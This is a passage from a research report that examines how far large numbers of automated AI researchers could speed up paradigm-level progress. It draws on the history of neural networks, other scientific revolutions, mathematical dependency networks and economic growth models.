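| Trained convolutional networks (1989) | Backpropagation | Yes | Ideas |
| Diagnosis of vanishing gradients (1991) | Backpropagation | Yes | Ideas, lack of interest |
| LSTM (1997) | Diagnosis of vanishing gradients | Yes | Ideas |
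| AlexNet (2012) | Convolutional networks | Yes | Computing power, data |
| Attention (2014) | LSTM | Doubtful | Computing power, data |
| Residual connections (2015) | AlexNet, perhaps LSTM | Partly | Computing power, ideas |
| Transformer (2017) | Attention, residual connections | Yes | Ideas |
| Scaling laws (2020) | Transformer | Partly | Computing power |
| Human feedback (2022) | Transformer, scaling laws | Transformer yes, scaling laws partly | Computing power, data |
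| Reasoning models (2024) | Transformer, human feedback | Transformer yes, human feedback doubtful | Ideas, computing power |

If every link in the table counts, the longest chain has ten of the fourteen milestones. One chain of this length runs through the threshold neuron, the perceptron, backpropagation, convolutional networks, AlexNet, residual connections, the transformer, scaling laws, human feedback and reasoning models. Another has vanishing gradients, LSTM and attention in place of convolutional networks, AlexNet and residual connections. These two routes developed largely in parallel from 1989 until the transformer combined them in 2017.

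The nine gaps in the image-recognition chain are 15, 28, 3, 23, 3, 2, 3, 2 and 2 years long. The three longest make up 66 of the 81 years, and they are also the ones in which researchers most clearly lacked computers or data. From AlexNet onwards, the gaps average 2.4 years. At that pace, all nine would have taken about 22 years.

A stricter count gives almost the same answer. Without the doubtful links, and without convolution, which a standard transformer doesn't use, six milestones remain: the perceptron, backpropagation, large networks on graphics chips, residual connections, the transformer and reasoning models. The last three of the five links between them took twelve years, an average of four years each. At that pace, all five would have taken about twenty years.

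A reasonable guess is therefore that people would have needed roughly twenty years if they had had plentiful chips and data from the start. This estimate could be too high, because researchers were often waiting for larger computers even after 2012. The computing budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The estimate could also be too low if the early ideas were harder to find than the later ones, as Kuhn's account of fields without a paradigm suggests.

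Tracing today's language models back to the ideas they were built on also makes the history look more serial than it was, because it leaves out thousands of failed attempts, many of which researchers made in parallel. It can show the order in which the successful ideas came, but not how many people it took to find each one.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images, matured after graphics chips had become common. In 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed adding noise to images step by step until nothing recognisable remained, and training a network to reverse the process. The results were modest. In 2019, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a closely related method from a different starting point. In 2020, Jonathan Ho and colleagues simplified the training and produced high-quality images. In 2021, diffusion models beat generative adversarial networks, the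 leading older method, and in 2022 the public could use several diffusion models to make pictures from text.

Diffusion models therefore took about six years to mature, compared with 54 for neural networks as a whole. Much of the five-year gap after 2015 seems to have been due to lack of interest, since most researchers in image generation were working on adversarial networks. Many AI researchers told to improve every neglected method might well have shortened that gap. Diffusion models also inherited a lot from earlier deep learning, including convolutional networks, residual connections and training software, so they are a better guide to the development of a new branch of deep learning than to the development of a replacement for it.

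### Alexander's forecast

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that human-level AI could arrive soon even if it needs a new paradigm. He is replying to people who argue that this need means it must be far off. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more.

To get a probability from the rule, suppose that the present is a random moment in the gap between the last advance and the next. If T years have passed so far, the remaining wait is shorter than t only if more than T/(T + t) of the gap is already over. At a random moment, the chance of that is 1 − T/(T + t), which gives:

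P(wait < t) = t/(T + t)

The chance is 50% when t equals T and 25% when t is a third of T. Alexander dates the transformer to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010.

| Size of the next advance | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| As large as deep learning | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |

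Alexander emphasises the 25% column because three to five years is about how long it will take according to people who expect language models to be enough. He also considers the objection that ideas get harder to find, but thinks growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this, so advances come at a roughly constant rate. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems will add to it, so he expects the actual wait to be shorter than the law predicts.

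The formula doesn't account for what the next advance depends on. Alexander's list has a gap of 43 years between the multilayer perceptron of 1967 and modern deep learning. In 1970, the formula would have given a 50% chance of the next advance within three years, but it took forty. At the start of 2010, it would have given only a 25% chance within 14 years, but the advance came that year. These two misses don't refute the formula, which allows for both long and short waits, but someone who had checked the prerequisites would have made a better prediction each time. Computers were far too slow in 1970, whereas by 2010 researchers had cheap graphics chips, a large set of labelled images and a training method that worked.

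In his argument about growing numbers, he also assumes that more researchers shorten the wait, which is the point in dispute. The short gaps after 2012 seem to support him, but the number of researchers and the supply of chips grew together, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered more.

The choice of starting dates also matters. Deep learning in 2010 was an old idea that had begun to succeed, while the transformer in 2017 was a new one. Counting deep learning from backpropagation in 1986 raises T to 40 and moves the 25% point from about five years to thirteen. An advance on that scale within five years would probably have to build on an already published idea.

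Alexander thinks this is likely. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the leading companies try out existing proposals. He also expects the winning proposal to mature quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but most of that time went on scaling up, and the companies now have the chips needed for that.

A correction to the scaling laws shows that this is partly right. According to the 2020 laws, most additional computing power should go to larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla and showed that training data should grow as fast as model size. The earlier study was wrong partly because its models were too small. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the mistake lasted two years because it made little difference until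 training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs. A company with today's chips could do those runs much sooner.

But the company would have to do them again for the new paradigm. Finding the best way to scale transformers took the field many years, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns that other designs might require similar effort. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers also learned how to pretrain a general-purpose model and then adapt it, make models follow instructions, and handle longer texts. Some of these discoveries depended on others. For example, nobody could have collected useful ratings of a chatbot's answers before a model gave answers worth rating. Existing chips would probably shorten those five years considerably, but the company would still need several rounds of experiments.

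There may also be fewer proposals available than Alexander supposes. Klinger and colleagues analysed the topics of AI papers and found that their diversity had stagnated. Research involving companies tended to be less diverse and more influential than academic research, and it concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

### A few large steps or many small ones

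In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which discoveries made language models more efficient. By an earlier estimate, a model in 2023 needed 22,000 times less computation than one in 2012 to reach the same performance. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of these removals less than doubled the computation needed.

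They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. The combined gain from all the changes, extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, is a factor of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply rather than add, the table gives each change's share of the logarithm of that total.

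| Change | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the smaller changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress came in bursts, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. Their figures are extrapolated a very long way, from transformers with at most 29 million parameters. The figures also depend heavily on how well LSTMs would have scaled, and nobody has tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers. Their total is lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data, or many small improvements that they didn't count, might explain the gap.

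Multiplying the separately measured gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer at small scale, predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the actual gain was 7.9 times. The improvements overlapped, so each one helped less when combined with the others. A thousand AI researchers who each tuned a different component would probably run into the same problem. They would need further rounds of work to test the improvements together and revise them.

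The transformer's inventors started with attention, residual connections and graphics chips. The study attributes their combined effect to the change of architecture, so it doesn't measure how many earlier steps that change required. The transformer's large share therefore doesn't show that one lucky experiment, of the kind that parallel search is good at finding, could replace decades of work.

Other kinds of algorithm have improved more evenly. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Katja Grace's study of chess and Go programs, physics simulations and several kinds of mathematical problem solver. She found that progress tended to be incremental and fairly smooth over periods of years, but warned that her examples probably overrepresent fields that were advancing quickly.

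The large steps may also reflect what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the usual reading with an extreme model. If A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training, a system's capability is

C = min(A, T) · T

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips. A million AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon reach that point. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because the field was scaling up. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for and found other kinds of improvement.

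DeepSeek is a partial test, because US export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Josephson reports that its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's most effective innovations still worked best at scale, although its training run was itself large. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that such algorithms could support arguments for or against runaway progress through software alone, depending on the other modeling assumptions.

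### How much work a simple idea needs

Byrnes expects the next paradigm to resemble the learning algorithm of the human brain. In *Foom and Doom 1*, he argues that this algorithm has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet. Once a system built on it does something impressive that language models can't do, he thinks it will need 0 to 30 more person-years of research to become superintelligent. He notes that *AI 2027* puts the comparable figure in the millions.

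If Byrnes is right, extra copies would hardly matter at that stage. He expects it to last two years at most, and fifteen people could put in 30 person-years in that time. But his figure covers only what happens after the new paradigm has overtaken the old one in some respect, when maturation, as this report defines it, is mostly over. He accepts that reaching that point will take a lot of work, and says people have already spent decades on it.

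Ryan Greenblatt replied that a simple core doesn't make an algorithm quick to develop. He wrote that much of what makes modern language models work would fit into a 30-page guide, yet took many years of research to discover. He expects weaker versions of any new paradigm to come first. Companies could combine these with language models and run them on huge computers long before anyone made the method efficient. Another commenter added that evolution works by small changes, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that were each useful on their own.

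Byrnes answered that a partial version of the brain's algorithm would do nothing that existing methods can't, so it would attract little attention until it was almost complete. A third commenter compared this to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. The copy might not run until the last piece is in place, even though evolution may have reached the brain's design through simpler versions that worked.

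The history of neural networks supports Greenblatt on the main point. Backpropagation, attention and residual connections can each be explained in about a page, but decades passed before they worked together in one system. The history also gives Byrnes some support, because the transformer needed no separate period of maturation for translation. It beat the best existing translation systems in the paper that introduced it.

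Byrnes later used Gundlach's results to defend his position. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that, apart from the transformer and the correct way to scale it, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably increased training efficiency by less than a factor of ten. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly approach the limit of what a new method can do with the available data and hardware.

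Byrnes checked the estimate against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 about seven years later, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that the drop could come from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), more efficient code (2.5) and better data (8). These factors are guesses that fit the total, and he calls the whole comparison weak evidence about a future paradigm.

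Byrnes puts training on human feedback and reasoning in a separate category because he doesn't think efficiency is a good measure of it. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that it is, since a small model with this training can match a much larger one without it. The commenter added that reasoning training made advanced mathematics and programming possible, which had been far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models, which came seven years after the transformer, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation. That is as much as Byrnes allows for all the improvements to the core algorithm since 2018.

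## What other paradigms and studies of science show

The longest delays in the history of neural networks came from a lack of computers and data. Quantum mechanics took 27 years to establish, plate tectonics 56 and molecular biology 22. Each had only a few main steps, and the delays had different causes.

### Three paradigms

| Quantum mechanics | Plate tectonics | Molecular biology |
|---|---|---|
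| 1900: Planck assumes that matter gives off and takes up energy in fixed packets, or quanta | 1912: Wegener proposes that continents drift | 1944: Avery's group finds that DNA can pass on a trait in bacteria |
| 1905: Einstein treats light itself as quanta | Early 1950s: Tharp finds a valley along the crest of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge | 1953: Watson and Crick work out the structure of DNA |
| 1913: Bohr applies quanta to the hydrogen atom | 1962: Hess suggests that new sea floor forms at such ridges and spreads outwards | 1961: Nirenberg and Matthaei decipher the first word of the genetic code |
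| 1924: De Broglie proposes that matter has a wavelength | 1963: Vine and Matthews explain magnetic stripes on the sea floor as a record of spreading | 1966: Biologists complete the code |
| 1925–26: Heisenberg and Schrödinger each find a general theory | 1967–68: McKenzie, Morgan and others describe the Earth's surface as moving plates | |
| 1927: Heisenberg derives the uncertainty principle | | |

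The longest gap in the development of quantum mechanics came after Bohr's 1913 model, which explained hydrogen but failed for helium. Physicists spent twelve years trying to repair it. In 1925 Heisenberg replaced it with a theory that had no electron orbits. A few months later, Schrödinger reached an equivalent theory by developing de Broglie's idea of matter waves.

The wave route might have been much quicker. De Broglie combined two formulas, E = hν and E = mc², that physicists had known since 1905. He also noticed that a whole number of waves fits around each of Bohr's orbits. Someone could have made that connection soon after 1913, although the First World War took up four of the eleven years before de Broglie did. Schrödinger turned the idea into an equation in about two months. So part of the delay was probably due to luck and to how few people thought along these lines, and a larger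 and more varied group might have shortened it.

Missing data delayed plate tectonics. In 1912, Wegener pointed to matching coastlines, fossils and rocks, but geologists objected that no known force could push continents through the ocean floor. They knew little about the ocean floor until ships surveyed it with echo sounders and with magnetometers developed to find submarines in the Second World War. More theorists in 1912 would have helped less than these ships and instruments. Such surveys take years, but they can run in parallel, because fifty ships can survey fifty strips of ocean at once.

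Once geologists had the data, they took six years to get from Hess's proposal to the theory of plate tectonics. Parallel work helped in that period. The Canadian geologist Lawrence Morley had the same explanation for the magnetic stripes on the seafloor as Vine and Matthews, but two journals rejected his paper. Meanwhile, other researchers were dating reversals of the Earth's magnetic field in lava on land, and by 1966 their dates matched the stripes.

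Molecular biology had a stage that more thinkers could not have shortened by thinking alone. DNA is written in four chemical letters, and theorists suspected that words of three letters stood for the 20 amino acids that make up proteins. That gives 64 possible words. In 1957 Crick and two colleagues suggested that only some of them have a meaning, chosen so that a cell that started reading at the wrong letter would find nonsense. This rules out the four words that repeat one letter, and allows only one word from each set of three rotations, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. The number of meaningful words is then at most

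(64 − 4)/3 = 20

The theory matched the number of amino acids exactly, but it was wrong. In 1961 Nirenberg and Matthaei put an artificial molecule with a single repeated letter into a cell extract, and the extract produced a protein, which the theory had ruled out. After that, the work was easy to divide, and several laboratories worked on the remaining words at once. A technique introduced in 1964 let them test three-letter words one at a time, and they finished within five years of the first result.

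### Two projects that divided well

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the clear goal of reading the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Twenty centres in six countries divided the work by region of the genome. Coverage rose from about 10% to more than 90% in roughly fifteen months, ending in 2000. But the centres had spent most of the preceding decade mapping the chromosomes and waiting for cheaper, faster machines. They declared the sequence finished in 2003, with about 8% still missing. The missing stretches were so repetitive that researchers could not assemble them until machines could read much longer pieces of DNA, and they completed the sequence only in 2022. More copies of a researcher would have helped most during the fifteen months of sequencing, which were already the fastest part of the project.

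Even the maps may not have been necessary. The company Celera skipped mapping, broke the whole genome into fragments and used computers to fit them together. It had a draft at about the same time as the public project, although it also used that project's data.

The Manhattan Project ran several methods of producing bomb material in parallel because in 1942 its leaders couldn't tell which would work. They built separate plants to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation and by gaseous diffusion, built reactors to make plutonium, and dropped a plan for centrifuges. They later added a thermal diffusion plant, and by 1945 they were running the three uranium methods in sequence, with the output of one plant feeding the next. Pursuing several methods was expensive, and most of the project's cost of about $2 billion went on producing uranium and plutonium.

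Adding physicists could not have removed one wait in the design of the plutonium bomb. The laboratory at Los Alamos received the first plutonium made in a reactor in spring 1944. Measurements that could not have been made without this plutonium showed that the chain reaction would start too early in the planned design, which fired one piece of metal into another. Since 1943, a small group had been studying an alternative in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. The laboratory reorganised around this design in August and tested it the following July. The early work on this unlikely alternative had saved perhaps a year.

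### Tracing what an advance depended on

Historians choose which steps to include in a chronology, and other researchers have tried to trace more systematically how later work depends on earlier work. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), a study for the US National Science Foundation, worked backwards from five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique for studying unstable molecules. It charted the main research events behind each innovation and sorted them by purpose. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), some events dated back to the 1850s. About 70% were research without a practical mission, and this kind of research peaked twenty to thirty years before the innovation.

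Project Hindsight, an earlier study of military technology, looked back only 20 years. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 75–80% of the non-mission research in TRACES had already taken place 15 to 20 years before the innovations appeared, so a short window would have missed much of it.

These lags are poor estimates of serial depth because they can include years in which nobody saw a use for the results. The chemists whose work on crystals led to ferrites, later used in computer memory, weren't trying to build computers. TRACES does suggest that a laboratory can't simply commission the research it will need, because nobody knows in advance which results will matter. A million AI researchers could explore many directions without a fixed goal, but they would still have to recognise which results belonged together.

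Citations offer another way to trace dependence. Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation indexing, tested this on Isaac Asimov's history of the genetic code. He drew one diagram from the events and connections in Asimov's book and another from the references in the original papers, and the two agreed closely (*Citation Analysis as a Method of Historical Research into Science*).

*Connectivity in a Citation Network* (Hummon and Doreian, 1989) looks for the main line of development in the DNA literature. Its method, main path analysis, scores each link between two papers by how many routes through the network include it. If two early papers both lead to paper A, A leads only to B, and three later papers build on B, then the link from A to B lies on 2 × 3 = 6 routes, more than any other link. The main path follows the links with the highest scores.

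The main path through a citation network is often close to the longest one. Price and Evans, in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, studied more than twenty real networks and found that searching for the longest paths gave similar results. But a long path of citations isn't a chain of necessary steps, because researchers cite some work they could have done without and leave out some work they rely on. Rumelhart and colleagues did not cite Linnainmaa's mathematics of backpropagation, for example, so a citation network would have no direct link between them.

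Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, used 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles to measure how far inventions are from science. A patent that cites an article directly has a distance of one, a patent that cites such a patent has a distance of two, and so on. They found that 61% of patents connect to an earlier article. Connected patents are typically two to four steps from the nearest article, as are connected articles from the nearest patent. Because these distances measure only the shortest route, an invention can be two steps from one article and still depend on a much longer chain of other inventions. The study is therefore better evidence that science and technology are connected than that the path between them is short.

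### The depth of mathematics

Mathematics provides a more exact network of dependencies. Mathlib is a large library of mathematics written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The software records every earlier definition or theorem that a proof uses. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counted 308,129 definitions, theorems and other entries in the library in February 2026, arranged in 84 layers of dependencies. If each entry took the same time, dividing the number of entries by the number of layers suggests that about 3,700 people could be fully useful at once.

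*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) analysed a version from October 2025 and found 463,719 entries with a greatest depth of about 300, which gives about 1,500 people. The difference probably comes from what each team counted as an entry or a dependency. On either count, the library is very wide compared with its depth, but a million people could not all have worked on it usefully for long.

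How people organise the work can also lengthen the chain. Li and colleagues found that the library's 7,563 files form 153 layers, but the entries inside them form only 84. A file that needs one result must import the whole file containing it and everything that file imports. A laboratory that divided its research into large packages could create unnecessary waiting in the same way.

The order of proofs in a library also differs from the order of discovery. In Mathlib, π depends on a formal construction of the real numbers, which mathematicians worked out in the nineteenth century. Archimedes calculated π to good accuracy two thousand years earlier. Mathematicians can also work from an unproved result and fill in the proof later. Logical depth can therefore be greater than the number of steps discovery required. It could also be smaller, because a library leaves out the failed attempts that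 led people to the right definitions.

Aksenov and colleagues' main result suggests why some of the depth is hard to avoid. They calculated how long each entry would be if every term were repeatedly replaced by its definition until only basic symbols remained. The length roughly doubles with each layer, and the longest entry would have about 10^104 symbols. Definitions keep mathematics short enough to use. If the labour of working without them grew in proportion to the length, a million times more labour would make up for losing only about twenty layers, because 2^20 is about a million.

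AI agents have now built a network of this kind. In *FormaTheoria*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used them to translate parts of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. About a hundred mathematicians had produced the original proof over several decades. The agents took about seven months, and their work included a theorem that a human team had taken six years to formalise in another language.

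The network behind the project's final theorem has 30,298 entries. Half of them have a depth of two or less, but the final theorem has a depth of 458. If every entry took the same time, only about 66 workers could be kept busy on average, far fewer than in Mathlib as a whole. Each depth from 342 to 360 has exactly one entry, which suggests that this stretch is nearly serial. However, the agents split proofs into many small helper results, so the depth in steps may overstate how long the work must take.

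In a separate test on one theorem, Nie and colleagues compared agents working one at a time with up to ten working in parallel. The parallel agents took 12.3 hours instead of 51.4, making them 4.2 times as fast, and processed 45.7% more text. The longest single run took 7.6 hours, so unless the agents could split that run, even an unlimited number of them would have been at most 6.8 times as fast as agents working one at a time.

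All the agents in this test received the definitions and the statements of the theorems in advance. In the main project, the agents had to discover much of the network as they went. They were given three books and found that they also needed material from twelve other sources. Researchers developing a new paradigm would know even less about the network in advance and couldn't look up the missing steps in a book.

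### Crowded fields

The limits described so far come from the structure of the work, but a large number of researchers may also slow a field down. For *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They measured how unequally citations are distributed among papers and compared the ranking of each field's fifty most-cited papers from year to year. In fields that publish many papers each year, the most-cited papers keep their positions for longer and are harder for new papers to displace.

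Chu and Evans attribute this to overloaded readers. As Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) describes it, researchers compare each new paper with existing paradigms instead of judging it on its merits. A new idea also has little time to spread before other papers crowd it out. But large fields are often old, and Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplementary information that they can't rule out the passage of time as the cause. An established set of central ideas may also help a field to grow, and a stable list of top papers may mean that a field has found ideas worth keeping.

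Each of a million AI researchers would see only a tiny fraction of what the others produced, because they would write faster than people as well as read much faster. But if every researcher reads 250 papers a year and writes two, the average paper has 125 readers however large the field is. The difficulty is spreading a good idea from those readers to everyone else. An AI laboratory could organise this better than a scientific community does. With a million researchers, it could sort their two million new papers into groups of a hundred, have one researcher pick the best from each group, and repeat the process with the chosen papers. After three rounds, two papers would be left for every researcher to read. The laboratory could also assign more researchers to reading and fewer to writing.

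This works only if the judges recognise a good idea that doesn't fit the existing paradigm, and copies of one model may all fail to do so. There is already some evidence that AI narrows research. Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but together covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. This appears to be because AI is most useful on problems that already have plenty of data. The scientists were humans using AI tools, so the result may not apply to automated researchers. Djajadikerta suggests testing this by running groups of AI agents under different conditions and comparing, for example, small isolated teams with large connected ones.

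### Mathematics in 2026

In July 2026, AI helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem that had been open since 1939. It concerns maps that take one point to another using only addition and multiplication. Some of these maps can be reversed near every point, meaning that two points very close together never land in the same place. The conjecture was that any such map can also be reversed as a whole. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample with the company's model Fable 5 and announced it in a casual social media post.

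The counterexample is a map in three dimensions that sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

Checking this takes a few minutes of arithmetic, and a slightly longer calculation confirms that the map can be reversed near every point. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) dated their computer-checked proof 20 July, the day of the announcement. They report that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, prompted the question.

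A mathematician in 1939 could have checked the same example with pencil and paper, so the 87 years are very weak evidence of how many dependent steps the answer required. At least some famous problems are hard because a short answer has to be found among an enormous number of possibilities, and many searchers can look for it at once.

Still, more searchers alone would probably not have found it. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that a map of this complexity would normally have to satisfy about 1,300 equations, far more than the number of adjustable coefficients. He thinks brute force was highly unlikely to succeed. Fable therefore seems to have succeeded more through good judgement about where to search than through a large number of attempts. The example is also a favourable case, because one counterexample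 is enough to refute a general claim. Proving a general claim may take a long chain of new results, and the two-dimensional version of the conjecture is still open.

The answer came without an explanation. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of variables appear in the map but not the numbers in front of them. Tao explained more in a post written a day after the announcement. He starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three inputs lead to the same output. Small changes to an input can't turn one choice of factor into another, so the map can still be reversed locally. One step in the construction still looks like a coincidence to Tao, who has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation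 for it.

Many mathematicians consider such explanations the purpose of their work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, calls for action on the challenges that AI poses to mathematical research. Fields medallist Peter Scholze supported the declaration, saying that "the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics" (Universiteit Leiden, 2026). In September, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for understanding.

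Automated researchers would need concepts they could reuse, even though they might not need people to understand their results, and a correct answer doesn't always supply such concepts. Djajadikerta describes a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems that predicted the orbits of planets accurately without acquiring any representation of gravity. Its predictions would be little help in developing a theory of tides, whereas Newton's law of gravity applies to both orbits and tides.

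Building a paradigm is more like finding Newton's law than finding a counterexample, because it requires new concepts. Mathematicians could explain the Jacobian counterexample within a day because they already had the necessary concepts. Tao's explanation relies on the resultant, a test for whether two polynomials share a root, which is much older than the conjecture.

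## What growth models assume about parallel research

Most forecasts of what automated researchers could achieve don't trace individual discoveries. They rely on a formula from economics that relates the number of researchers to the pace of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress within a decade, uses this version:

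growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

### The standard equation

A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, and the constant α only sets the units. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances. With a β of 2.4, the value in that paper, doubling the level of technology cuts the growth that the same number of researchers can produce to about a fifth.

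The parallelization exponent, λ, describes how the speed of progress changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes", and its most obvious cause is duplicated work. The table gives the speedup from much larger increases in the number of researchers.

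| λ | 1,000 times as many researchers | 1,000,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 63 | 4,000 |
| 0.75 | 180 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The formula puts no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up a project. At a λ of 0.5, a project that takes fifty years would take 18 days with a million times as many researchers, and 26 minutes with a trillion times as many. A lower λ makes the speedup grow more slowly but doesn't cap it, so the formula can't describe a project with a fixed number of steps that must be done one after another.

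This flaw is hard to detect from small changes in staff. Suppose a project takes 1,000 people 50 years: 20 for sequential steps that more people can't speed up, and 30 for work that can be split among any number of people. With 2,000 people, it would take 35 years, which is 1.43 times as fast, so an economist would estimate λ at about 0.5. With that value, the formula predicts that a million people would finish in 1.6 years, but they would need 20 years and 11 days.

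### Where the values of λ come from

The λ in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is 0.75. It is an assumption taken from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how much research it takes to sustain progress. Historical growth rates can't supply the value on their own. For growth to remain steady while technology advances, S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. It follows that

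growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

The number of researchers has grown by about 4% a year. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, technology improves by 1.25% a year, and a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.96 gives the same rate. If λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β is 3.1, which gives 1.29%. We can therefore estimate the ratio of the two exponents from the historical record, but we learn very little about λ itself.

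The difference matters when the number of researchers jumps. To make progress ten times as fast overnight, a society would need 10^(1/λ) times as many researchers. That is ten times as many if λ is 1, 22 times if it is 0.75 and about 2,200 times if it is 0.3.

Other evidence on λ is thin. The paper cites work by Jones and Williams that suggests a value above 0.5. It also cites Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that about half of the apparent crowding occurs because the ablest people become researchers first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. Copies of an AI model are equally able, which would put λ closer to 1, but their similarity could lower it.

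The choice of formula matters even more than the value of λ. A footnote in the paper, based on a point by Trammell, replaces S^λ with the logarithm of S, because researchers would first divide up the work that is easiest to divide, leaving work that is increasingly serial. Both formulas give the same result for a small increase over today's numbers. If we ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas, a ten-million-fold increase gives a speedup of about 180,000 with the original formula and 13 with the logarithm. According to the footnote, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear with the logarithm.

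In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a λ of 0.6 but write that they are "not aware of good evidence" about its value. They assume that thinking contributes half of software progress and computing power for experiments the other half. The number of AI researchers therefore has an exponent of 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. Their speed has an exponent of 0.5, because making researchers faster doesn't add more of them who could interfere with each other's work.

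They apply this to the company from Forethought's interviews, which replaces each employee with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast:

- The additional copies make software progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast.
- The higher speed makes it 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast.

Together these give a factor of 15. After comparing this with surveys and other estimates, Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. They also let the exponent for copies vary from 0.15 to 0.6, so the 30 copies could contribute a factor of 1.7 to 7.7.

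An earlier report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025), explains runaway progress with an example in which λ is 1. A company has one AI system that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of its software, so the same chips can then run two systems. Each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, but there are twice as many systems to write them. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, so efficiency grows without limit within eight months.

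The acceleration depends on the systems not interfering with each other's work. With a λ of 0.5, two systems would together write only 1.4 papers a month. The second doubling would take 2.1 months instead of 1.5, and progress would slow down.

Eth and Davidson base their forecast on historical data instead. They define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4, and its central estimate for chess programs is 0.8. These figures compare software progress with the number of people who worked on it, so they already include any effort those people wasted by working in parallel. However, the number of people grew gradually, so the data don't show what happens when a company adds a million researchers at once.

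### What kind of research the estimates cover

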